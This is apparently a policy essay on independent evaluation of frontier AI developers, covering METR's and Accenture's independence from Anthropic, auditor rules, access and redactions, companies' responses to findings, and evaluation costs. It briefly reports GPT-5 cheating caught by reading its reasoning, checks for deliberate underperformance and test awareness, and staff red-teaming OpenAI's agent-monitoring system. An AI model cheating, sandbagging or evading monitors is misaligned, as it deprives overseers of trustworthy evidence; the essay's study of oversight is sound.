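The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges starts from METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR has also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some staff of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside, and that the same concern applies to the accountant's managers.

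METR takes no cash from AI companies, but Gyges objects that free use of their models is also worth money. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the autumn assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. This is more like a loan of equipment than a salary, but METR's other research also relies on free use of companies' models, which gives those companies some influence.

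The funding links are less direct. Gyges reports that the charity Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the organisation that METR grew out of. The charity's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR has mostly cut its ties to the charity, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

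Gyges's other objections concern METR's capacity and power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. The autumn assessment took about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. A small team can still be independent, but it has to rely more on what the company's staff choose to show it. Amodei's comparison with banking fits METR's access, but unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no legal authority, so Anthropic can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results.

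Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questioned in October whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

The best reply to these critics is that in November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether the company's July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably have stayed silent. METR also had the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted material and whether findings depended on that material, and it did so. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

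This is good evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic, but not that it would do so regardless of the consequences. They disagreed only about how close the models were to a threshold. A finding that Anthropic should stop training a model would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

Anthropic responds to the wider concern in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. This is a fair argument for having evaluators inside the company, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should choose them.

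Gyges goes too far in calling the choice of METR a deliberate attempt to sabotage oversight, because ties and a small staff are weak evidence of motive. But Gyges's suggestion that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results is practical, and METR could do this without Anthropic's permission. Keeping anyone with a close tie off a particular assessment would be more practical than banning all friendships with AI staff, since many of the people who understand these models have worked with one another.

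### Accenture at Anthropic

Accenture's ties to Anthropic are mainly commercial. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Accenture's staff will test models and their safeguards, try to attack them and assess whether they behave as intended. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

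Anthropic says independent evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic financially. Even if it received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, at $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of around $70 billion.

The Forum's test is stricter, because an evaluator must not have "other significant commercial business" with an AI company. Accenture seems to fail it. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it could lose sales to those clients. The risk of losing those sales may be a stronger incentive than the evaluation fee, and it would remain even if a government paid for the evaluation.

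Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, because a firm that installs AI for businesses and governments knows how they use it. A team that has watched a hospital connect Claude to its records may well think of failures that METR would miss, but Accenture may still prefer to describe them gently. It could reduce this problem by paying and promoting its evaluators without regard to sales of Claude, and by letting them publish without approval from the people who manage the partnership.

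Using both METR and Accenture is better than using either alone, because they are unlikely to hold back for the same reasons. METR's staff have no consulting contracts to protect, and Accenture does not rely on the charities that fund AI safety. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and is talking to other organisations, which partly meets the Forum's second condition, but all of them still need Anthropic's permission to get access.

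### Why investors accept auditors whom companies pay

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and investors rely on the results. Brundage and colleagues still rank financial statements among the things that get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does. The payment is tolerable because of the rules around it, many of which lawmakers wrote after scandals.

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In the previous year its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then changed the rules for auditors of companies listed on American stock markets:

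| Rule in financial audit | Nearest equivalent for AI evaluators in the US |
|---|---|
| The law requires an audit | Voluntary promises |
| Independent directors, not managers, hire the auditor and set its fee | The company chooses, with no rule about who decides |
| The auditor cannot do the client's bookkeeping or design its financial systems | A condition in the Forum's letter, which binds nobody |
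| The lead partner must hand over after five years | None |
| If an auditor takes a top finance job at a client, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year | None |
| A public oversight board inspects audit firms | None |

Securities rules also protect auditors who deliver bad news. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must promptly tell investors and disclose any important recent disagreements with the auditor. A similar rule for AI would still let a developer end an evaluator's access, but would require it to do so publicly. This would directly address the pressure that AEF-1 does not.

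Auditors can also be liable if they give false assurance. *Independent evaluations*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a commenter who pointed out that if AI auditors could face lawsuits too, they would need questions with something close to a yes-or-no answer. An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test in its safety framework, but no careful auditor would sign a statement that a new model is safe. Liability might therefore push evaluators away from the open-ended searches that find unexpected dangers.

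Financial auditors also have an easier task because they check accounts against detailed standards that others have written. An AI evaluator often has to decide what to measure while measuring it, which gives a company more room to influence the evaluation.

Developers could adopt the rule about who hires the auditor without waiting for a law. The White House accord calls for an independent committee of the board, which could choose the auditor, set the fee and receive the report. But the companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December and aim to convene their committees by 31 January. Unless a company's committee is already at work, managers will probably pick the auditor before it meets.

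## What evaluators need to see and publish, and whether companies act on it

Even a fully independent evaluator can judge only what a company lets it see, and any limits on what it may publish also limit what the public can judge. Testing and publication don't make a model safer unless the company acts on the findings.

### How deep an evaluator can look

Access to a model runs from the chatbot that anyone can use to the company's own staff and messages. Each level can answer a question about risk that the levels above it in this table cannot:

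| Access | A question that needs it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How does the chatbot reply to a user who mentions suicide? | A company's documents describe its safeguards but don't show how well they work |
| Programming interface (API), through which software sends prompts to the model | Does the model fail as often as once in 1,000 attempts? | Ruling this out takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, too many to type by hand |
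| Version without safeguards | What could attackers do once they got past the safeguards? | The safeguards block the answer |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and internal states (its activity while it works) | Does the model recognise a test without writing that it has? | Written output can leave this out |
| Training records | Did the developer train the model on the test questions? | A model can learn answers without being able to recite them |
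| Staff and internal messages | Did anyone object to the release, and what did managers do about it? | Scores and training records don't show how people made the decision |

Some useful material falls between these levels. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought", the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer caught many cases of cheating by reading GPT-5's reasoning. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

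Evaluators can also get information with less effort by sending the company written questions. OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and its answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. This works only if the company answers truthfully. Later in 2025, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Even with this access, METR acknowledged that its methods would not work if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

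Deep access also creates a security risk, because every outsider who has it is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but a copy of an unreleased model's weights would be far more valuable to steal. That risk is a good reason to do the most sensitive work on the developer's own premises and machines.

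### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced such an arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees work in its offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The work had begun long before the announcement and ran from 12 August to 29 October. It took about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. Six people would have done much more in that time, so the team behind the assessment may not be the same as the six people in the announcement.

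The evaluators saw a great deal. METR's own list, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes:

- measurements from pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful answers
- the computing power that went into training in each area
- benchmark scores for internal models
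- the company's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work
- forecasts of how a future model would perform.

The team also held about 15 interviews with staff. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, nor did it get to. It therefore had the deepest kind of access in the table but lacked one of the shallower kinds, and had to rely on Anthropic's scores for those models, much as it had when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1.

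### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. The estimates behind it vary widely:

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
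|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark results | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, which would make later progress look faster, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

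Including the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. These models also make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could still argue this. METR dated each internal model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees, which no outsider could have known.

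METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. On the simplest reading of the 80% figure, if the rate has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

The interviews helped explain how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait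 weeks for a training run, so the company as a whole speeds up much less than its staff feel they have.

Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was meant to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. There is no evidence that the result would have been embarrassing. But a company that can withdraw a check partway through can avoid an unwelcome finding, and nobody outside the company has the records to complete the check.

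### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It could disclose that evidence had been removed, and a table in the assessment lists what it saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

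Anthropic's reason was that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible. A competitor that saw a list of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research, for example, would know where to put its engineers. But the argument is stronger for technical details than for general findings. METR could presumably have told readers whether the evidence on bottlenecks suggested faster or slower progress without explaining how to remove any of them.

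The redactions have led to different readings of the report. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR sounds more cautious. It writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it. Readers who can't see the evidence can't tell how much it should change their views in either direction.

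Other METR reviews lost much less to redaction:

| Review | What METR used | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | The model, its reasoning and answers to a checklist | Review the text before publication | Details of the checklist, longer extracts of reasoning and some background |
| Misalignment section of a risk report (Anthropic, October 2026) | Only the internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
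| Speed of AI progress (Anthropic, November 2026) | Internal data and interviews | Redact anything not already public | Most of the key evidence |

Lucas Sato of METR said that the GPT-5 redactions did not affect the conclusions or tone. He thought it reasonable for a company to review a document that was not meant as formal oversight. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms of the October review. The reviewers made some small changes after feedback from Anthropic, but none to their conclusions.

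Anthropic could have blocked the October review completely, but it was published uncut. The November assessment was published without most of its best evidence, probably because its team had seen far more confidential information than the October reviewers, who had read only one document. Deeper access lets evaluators reach better conclusions but can make it harder for them to show how they reached them.

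Future terms may be somewhat better. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto the embedded team's findings and can require redactions only within categories defined in advance. However, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories. If "commercially sensitive" is a category, the limit may do little to restrict redactions.

A reviewer with no stake in the result, rather than the company, could make that decision for each passage. Redactions could also expire. The AI Evaluator Forum asks in its letter for them to last only a limited time, and a figure that would help a competitor in November 2026 will probably be of little use two years later. A third option is to give officials the full report. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report but wants the US Congress to obtain the complete one, by subpoena if necessary.

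METR has limited power to insist on any of this. It noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Access that the law can demand

The European Commission can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation. The employee-level access in its adopted rules for Article 92 should extend to a model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on, since some employees at a developer can use both. But few employees can see everything, and a developer could still dispute how much access a particular evaluation needs, although it risks a fine if it refuses access altogether.

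The Commission is in a much stronger position than METR, because Anthropic could not drop a question the Commission had formally asked. But the Commission can use this power only in limited circumstances and doesn't have to publish what it finds, so the public may learn less from the Commission than from METR.

### Researchers who test without an invitation

Most people who find faults in AI models have no agreement with the developer. A university researcher might use an ordinary account to test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. Companies' terms of use often forbid trying to bypass safeguards, so the company could close the account or sue, even though the researcher was trying to help.

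In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who break a rule in good faith and under set conditions. A company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting faults (the legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for this work (the technical safe harbour). Universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who qualifies for the technical protection. In practice, this protection matters as much as the legal one, because researchers without an account can't test the company's models.

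Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have since accepted a version of this. They agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they give access to after a model's release. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting faults, but the company normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 working days.

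These terms are better for publication than the ones METR had at Anthropic, but they protect only evaluators whom the company has accepted, not researchers with ordinary accounts. Companies have a fair reason to be cautious, because a criminal looking for help with a nerve agent could claim to be doing research. Requiring researchers to register before testing and to report their findings privately first would solve much of this problem, since few criminals would want the company to know their names.

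### When access does not produce evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, raises a further objection in its title. It appeared just after several leading companies promised to let evaluators into their operations, and it asks how to make sure the results are useful.

Evaluators who have access to a company's systems still need a question precise enough to answer and a method that others accept. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that both are often missing. Companies do not make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies do report scores on tests of good behaviour, but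 it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or taught it to do well on those tests.

Cotra therefore thinks that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgements that nobody can inspect. Six weeks later, Cotra's colleagues published conclusions about Anthropic that relied largely on redacted evidence.

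This is a good reason not to treat access as proof of safety, but a weak reason to deny evaluators access. The methods for measuring progress were immature, but METR still needed to see unreleased models' scores to tell that progress was probably speeding up. People also learn to measure things by trying. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too vaguely worded to provide much evidence about risk. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options, which would make the next survey more informative.

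Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, made a more practical version of the same complaint in October. According to EconoTimes, she thinks evaluators need expertise in the particular systems they examine, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She added that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, and that testing a model without the software around it may not show how an agent behaves. These are all reasons to agree on the question, the test setup and the form of the results before the evaluation begins.

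### What companies did with the findings

Good evidence can still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published in November 2026, looks at how often AI companies have publicly acted on what outsiders found. Its four researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and then narrowed down the findings:

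| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Separate findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Unfavourable findings about a named model or developer that might be a safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that also met set criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what might be a hazard, so companies can't easily dismiss the findings as irrelevant to them. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly credited to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings got such a response.

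The 86% may overstate the share of risks that companies ignored, because a developer that quietly fixed a weakness, or fixed it in the next model without saying who had found it, would count as not responding. Companies sometimes have good reason to be quiet, since announcing a fix can draw attention to older versions that still have the flaw. Evaluators who work with a company before a launch may also get problems fixed that never appear in a public report, which would make companies look less responsive than they are. But a company with redaction rights can keep an embarrassing finding out of a report, and a study of published findings would miss it.

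If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 (43%) would still lack an adequate response, and outsiders could not know which ones. This should worry officials who rely on outside evaluation as a safeguard, even if they trust the companies, because they cannot tell whether a known danger is still there.

The researchers found that policymakers had taken up just 40 of the 211 unfavourable findings (19%), and that only one case involved binding action.

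A company's public response can be hard to check. In 2026 one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. The Belfer Center's researchers were looking for specific fixes like these that a company credits to outsiders, but the public has only OpenAI's word that these fixes work.

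After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, the researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates accidents but cannot order changes. However, the Department of Transportation must reply in writing to the board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses.

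Under a similar duty, an AI developer could still reply that a finding was wrong or that the model was no longer in use. If it said it had fixed the problem, the evaluator who found the problem should get enough access to run the same test again.

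## What independent evaluation costs and who can pay for it

Checking whether a company has really fixed a fault means running the test again, which can cost as much as running it the first time. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study based partly on interviews with 16 experts, found that evaluations took a lot of time, money and labour. Outsiders without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access to its models, and organisers had trouble recruiting red teams with the right expertise. Most tests seemed to serve companies' needs or academics' curiosity more than regulators' questions. The institute wanted governments to support outside evaluators, for instance by certifying them and making sure they had access.

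Access has since improved for a few organisations. METR works inside Anthropic, the EU's Code of Practice generally requires outside evaluators, and government institutes test some models before release. But evaluators are getting less time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers report having days instead of weeks before a launch. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and hit its usage limit before they finish.

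### What an evaluator has to buy

Skilled staff are usually the biggest expense. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates the full cost of one technical employee in the US government at about $350,000 a year. It multiplies a salary of $195,200, near the ceiling for ordinary federal staff, by 1.8 to cover other running costs. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000). Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

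Charities can pay somewhat more, but not enough to match the companies. METR's tax filing for 2024, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists technical staff who earned between about $145,000 and $268,000, including pay from related organisations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an undated post that fundraising limits how many people METR can recruit, especially as AI companies' pay is rising so fast.

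The next expense is computing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, collects the prices of tests for AI agents:

| Test | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent answers questions that need web searches and other tools | Up to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
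| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models take nine benchmarks once each | About $40,000 |

One run is rarely enough, because an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. On τ-bench, a test of customer service, one agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Some of these prices come from models that are now out of date, so they are only a rough guide to current costs.

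Evaluators also pay people to attempt the same tasks as the models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour for this. At that rate, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make time for it.

Some test materials are expensive too. A customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a cybersecurity test based on serious flaws that nobody had made public. Its chief executive told Axios that one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company replied that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. This would be cheaper, but it would mean testing the model on other people's live systems.

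Trials with human subjects take even more hours. In the 2025 trial in which novices tried to carry out laboratory work with AI, 153 people could each attend 39 four-hour sessions, for a total of up to 23,868 hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, their time would cost up to about $600,000, not including the laboratory, materials and staff.

Secure premises and legal support are harder to price. An evaluator that handles unreleased models or instructions for making weapons needs isolated computers, vetted staff, and lawyers to negotiate access and respond if a developer threatens to sue. The Institute for Progress adds only 10% to staff costs for other overheads. That may be enough for a government agency that already has guarded buildings, but is probably too little for a small charity, because a secure room costs about the same for five people as for fifty.

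### What the main evaluators have

| Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | About 100 | £360 million in government backing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | At most about 43 on its current budget | About $15 million in the 2026 financial year |
| AI Office's evaluation unit (EU) | 36 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| METR (charity) | About 35 | Spent $8.2 million in 2024; raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026 |

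The New York Times compares AISI's £360 million with the $10 million that CAISI receives each year, but the figures are not directly comparable because the newspaper gives no period for the British sum. A hundred employees at $350,000 each would cost $35 million a year, so the £360 million (about $480 million) almost certainly covers several years. AISI says it also gives money to others, including more than £15 million in research grants.

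CAISI's $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The money from Congress is part of $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent agency, NIST, as members of the House of Representatives noted in a letter hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The ceiling of 43 staff is $15 million divided by $350,000 per person, and CAISI must have fewer if it buys any computing.

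The figure of 36 comes from Stan, who uses it only for the AI Office unit that uses the EU's new enforcement powers, and also calls this the evaluation unit. The number of people who can test a model is probably lower, since such a unit normally includes managers, lawyers and assistants. The Office buys some of the expertise it lacks. METR advises it on how to assess loss of control, under a contract that provides a small part of METR's income, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists technical consultations for the Office in 2026. Neither organisation gives the value of its contract.

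METR's recent fundraising of $71 million, announced in its *Updates*, is large for an organisation of its size. It would pay for about 200 technical staff for a year at $350,000 each. Money is probably no longer METR's main constraint, though it may have been when Barnes wrote. METR still needs to hire people who could earn far more elsewhere, and it needs companies to give it access.

### Cheaper answers, dearer tests

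In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today will cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two years. This helps anyone who wants to repeat an old test or check whether cheap models have reached a level of capability that was worrying last year.

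The falling price of reaching a given benchmark score is much less help to an evaluator with a new model to test. Part of the fall comes from cheaper models matching the scores of expensive ones. The evaluator can't substitute a cheaper model and has to pay whatever the newest one costs, because that is the model officials are asking about.

The tests also have to become harder. Early in 2026, the hardest tasks in METR's collection took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them. METR could then say only that the model's time horizon was between 5 and 66 hours of human work. One of its researchers told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the central estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

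METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). If evaluators had to match that pace, the human time needed for each new task would grow eightfold in a year. A task that takes a programmer eight hours costs $400 to check at METR's minimum rate, and its replacement a year later would take 64 hours and cost $3,200.

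AI cannot yet take over the expensive work of designing tests. METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

Shorter tests can save money, but mostly on older question-and-answer benchmarks. Researchers found that 100 well-chosen questions could estimate a model's score on the 14,000 questions in MMLU to within about 2%. For agent tests, the best known method cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because each task is long. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* finds no general method for tests in which models have to be trained. Shortening also works better for ranking models than for finding rare failures, because ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 can take 3,000 trials.

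Evaluators could save more money by sharing the full records of their test runs. Developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately to run the same test on the same model, then publish only a single score. With the full records, others could look for cheating or grading errors without paying to rerun the test. Someone other than the developer would still have to do at least one of the runs, because otherwise all the evidence would come from the developer.

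### A budget for one model

Suppose an evaluator has to test one new model for three risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 28 weeks of one person's work for each risk, at $350,000 a year | $565,000 |
| Support staff | One for every eight technical staff, at the same rate | $71,000 |
| Overheads | 10% of staff costs | $64,000 |
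| Outside specialists | 10% of the items above | $70,000 |
| Computing | Eight runs of one test for each risk, at $9,500 a run | $228,000 |
| **Total** | | **$998,000** |

The 28 weeks is the time METR spent assessing how fast Anthropic is improving its models. That assessment covered a single question about one company, so the figure is a plausible but imprecise guide to the time needed to assess one risk. The staff rate, the overheads and the allowance for specialists come from the Institute for Progress, and the ratio of support staff lies within the range it uses. The price of a run comes from PaperBench and stands in for the price of running any long and difficult agent test.

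The evaluation would cost about $1 million in total. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million, so the evaluation would add 1 to 2%. Most of the $1 million would go to staff. If computing became 13 times cheaper, the total would fall by only about a fifth, to $787,000. If the staff needed twice as long, it would rise to nearly $1.8 million.

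The think tank itself would set aside far less for computing, 8% of staff costs and overheads. That would be $56,000 here, enough to run each test twice but not eight times.

A short deadline also increases the number of people needed. The technical work in the budget would take one person 84 weeks. Eight people could do it in eleven weeks, but finishing in two weeks would take 42 people. Even that assumes they could all work at once, which they can't if they share one rate-limited connection.

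Some costs don't depend on the number of models, because evaluators can use the same tests and trials for several:

| Shared item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Building and repairing tests | Two technical staff for each risk | $2.10 million |
| People who attempt the tasks | Ten 160-hour tasks for each risk, two people per task, at $50 an hour | $0.48 million |
| Unpublished software flaws | Four, at $75,000 each | $0.30 million |
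| Participants in laboratory trials | Two trials like the one in 2025, at $25 an hour | $1.19 million |
| **Total** | | **$4.07 million** |

The numbers of staff, tasks and flaws in this table are guesses at what a modest programme would need. The prices come from the sources above, except for the participants' wage, which is assumed. On these assumptions, the yearly cost is about $4.1 million plus $1 million for each model.

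Four frontier models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial in 2025. At that pace, developers would release 26 major models a year, and testing them all would cost about $30 million. A stricter law could require tests of all 139 models that the large developers announced in 2025, which would cost about $143 million, although many of those models generate images or speech and wouldn't need the same tests.

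Testing 26 models would take 42 technical staff working all year without holidays, plus six more to build the tests. The AI Office's unit could not do this with its 36 people, even if they all did nothing but test models. The Commission doesn't have to test every model, but its current staff can check only a sample of the results that developers send in.

The Institute for Progress gets a similar figure for a basic American programme. It estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its job, and $84 million for all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including work on standards and foreign models. The full version allocates more to developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million) than to running evaluations and monitoring the field ($13.7 million). Even that may be too little, because the institute expects tests to last "many years before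 needing major updates". ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly perfect scores on one setup in about five months. If dangerous-capability tests go out of date even half as fast, their builders will have to keep working on them after the first set is finished.

### Six ways to pay

| Who pays | Independence | Stability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer directly | Weak, because the evaluator wants the next contract | Ends with the contract | Fast |
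| Developers, through a levy into a common fund | Strong if they can't choose the evaluator | High once the law is in force | Slow to set up, then fast |
| The public budget | Free of developers but open to political pressure | Depends on yearly votes | Slow to grow, but a funded institute can act quickly |
| Philanthropy | Depends on the donors' other interests | Weak if one donor dominates | Fast |
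| Insurers | Strong for losses they would have to cover | Depends on demand for insurance | Slow until insurers have data on claims |
| Government, through federally funded research centres | Free of developers but close to the sponsoring agency | Fairly high under existing contracts | Fast to start, but adds a step before each decision |

Developers can pay evaluators directly without any new law, as soon as both sides sign a contract. An evaluator with many clients can more easily refuse any one company, which limits each developer's influence. Epoch AI, for example, lists paid work for the EU AI Office, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others. Before accepting work, it considers whether it would keep full editorial independence, and it tries to charge at least as much as consultants do so that donors don't subsidise its clients. Even so, developers might all prefer an evaluator that doesn't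 embarrass them.

Donations don't necessarily remove that problem. Coefficient Giving, the charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026 and has provided about 96% of the donations for which Epoch publishes an amount. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it has a small financial interest in the success of the industry it measures. It discloses all this, and nothing suggests that either interest has changed a result. But if it lost Coefficient Giving's support, it would have to shrink or find a lot of other work.

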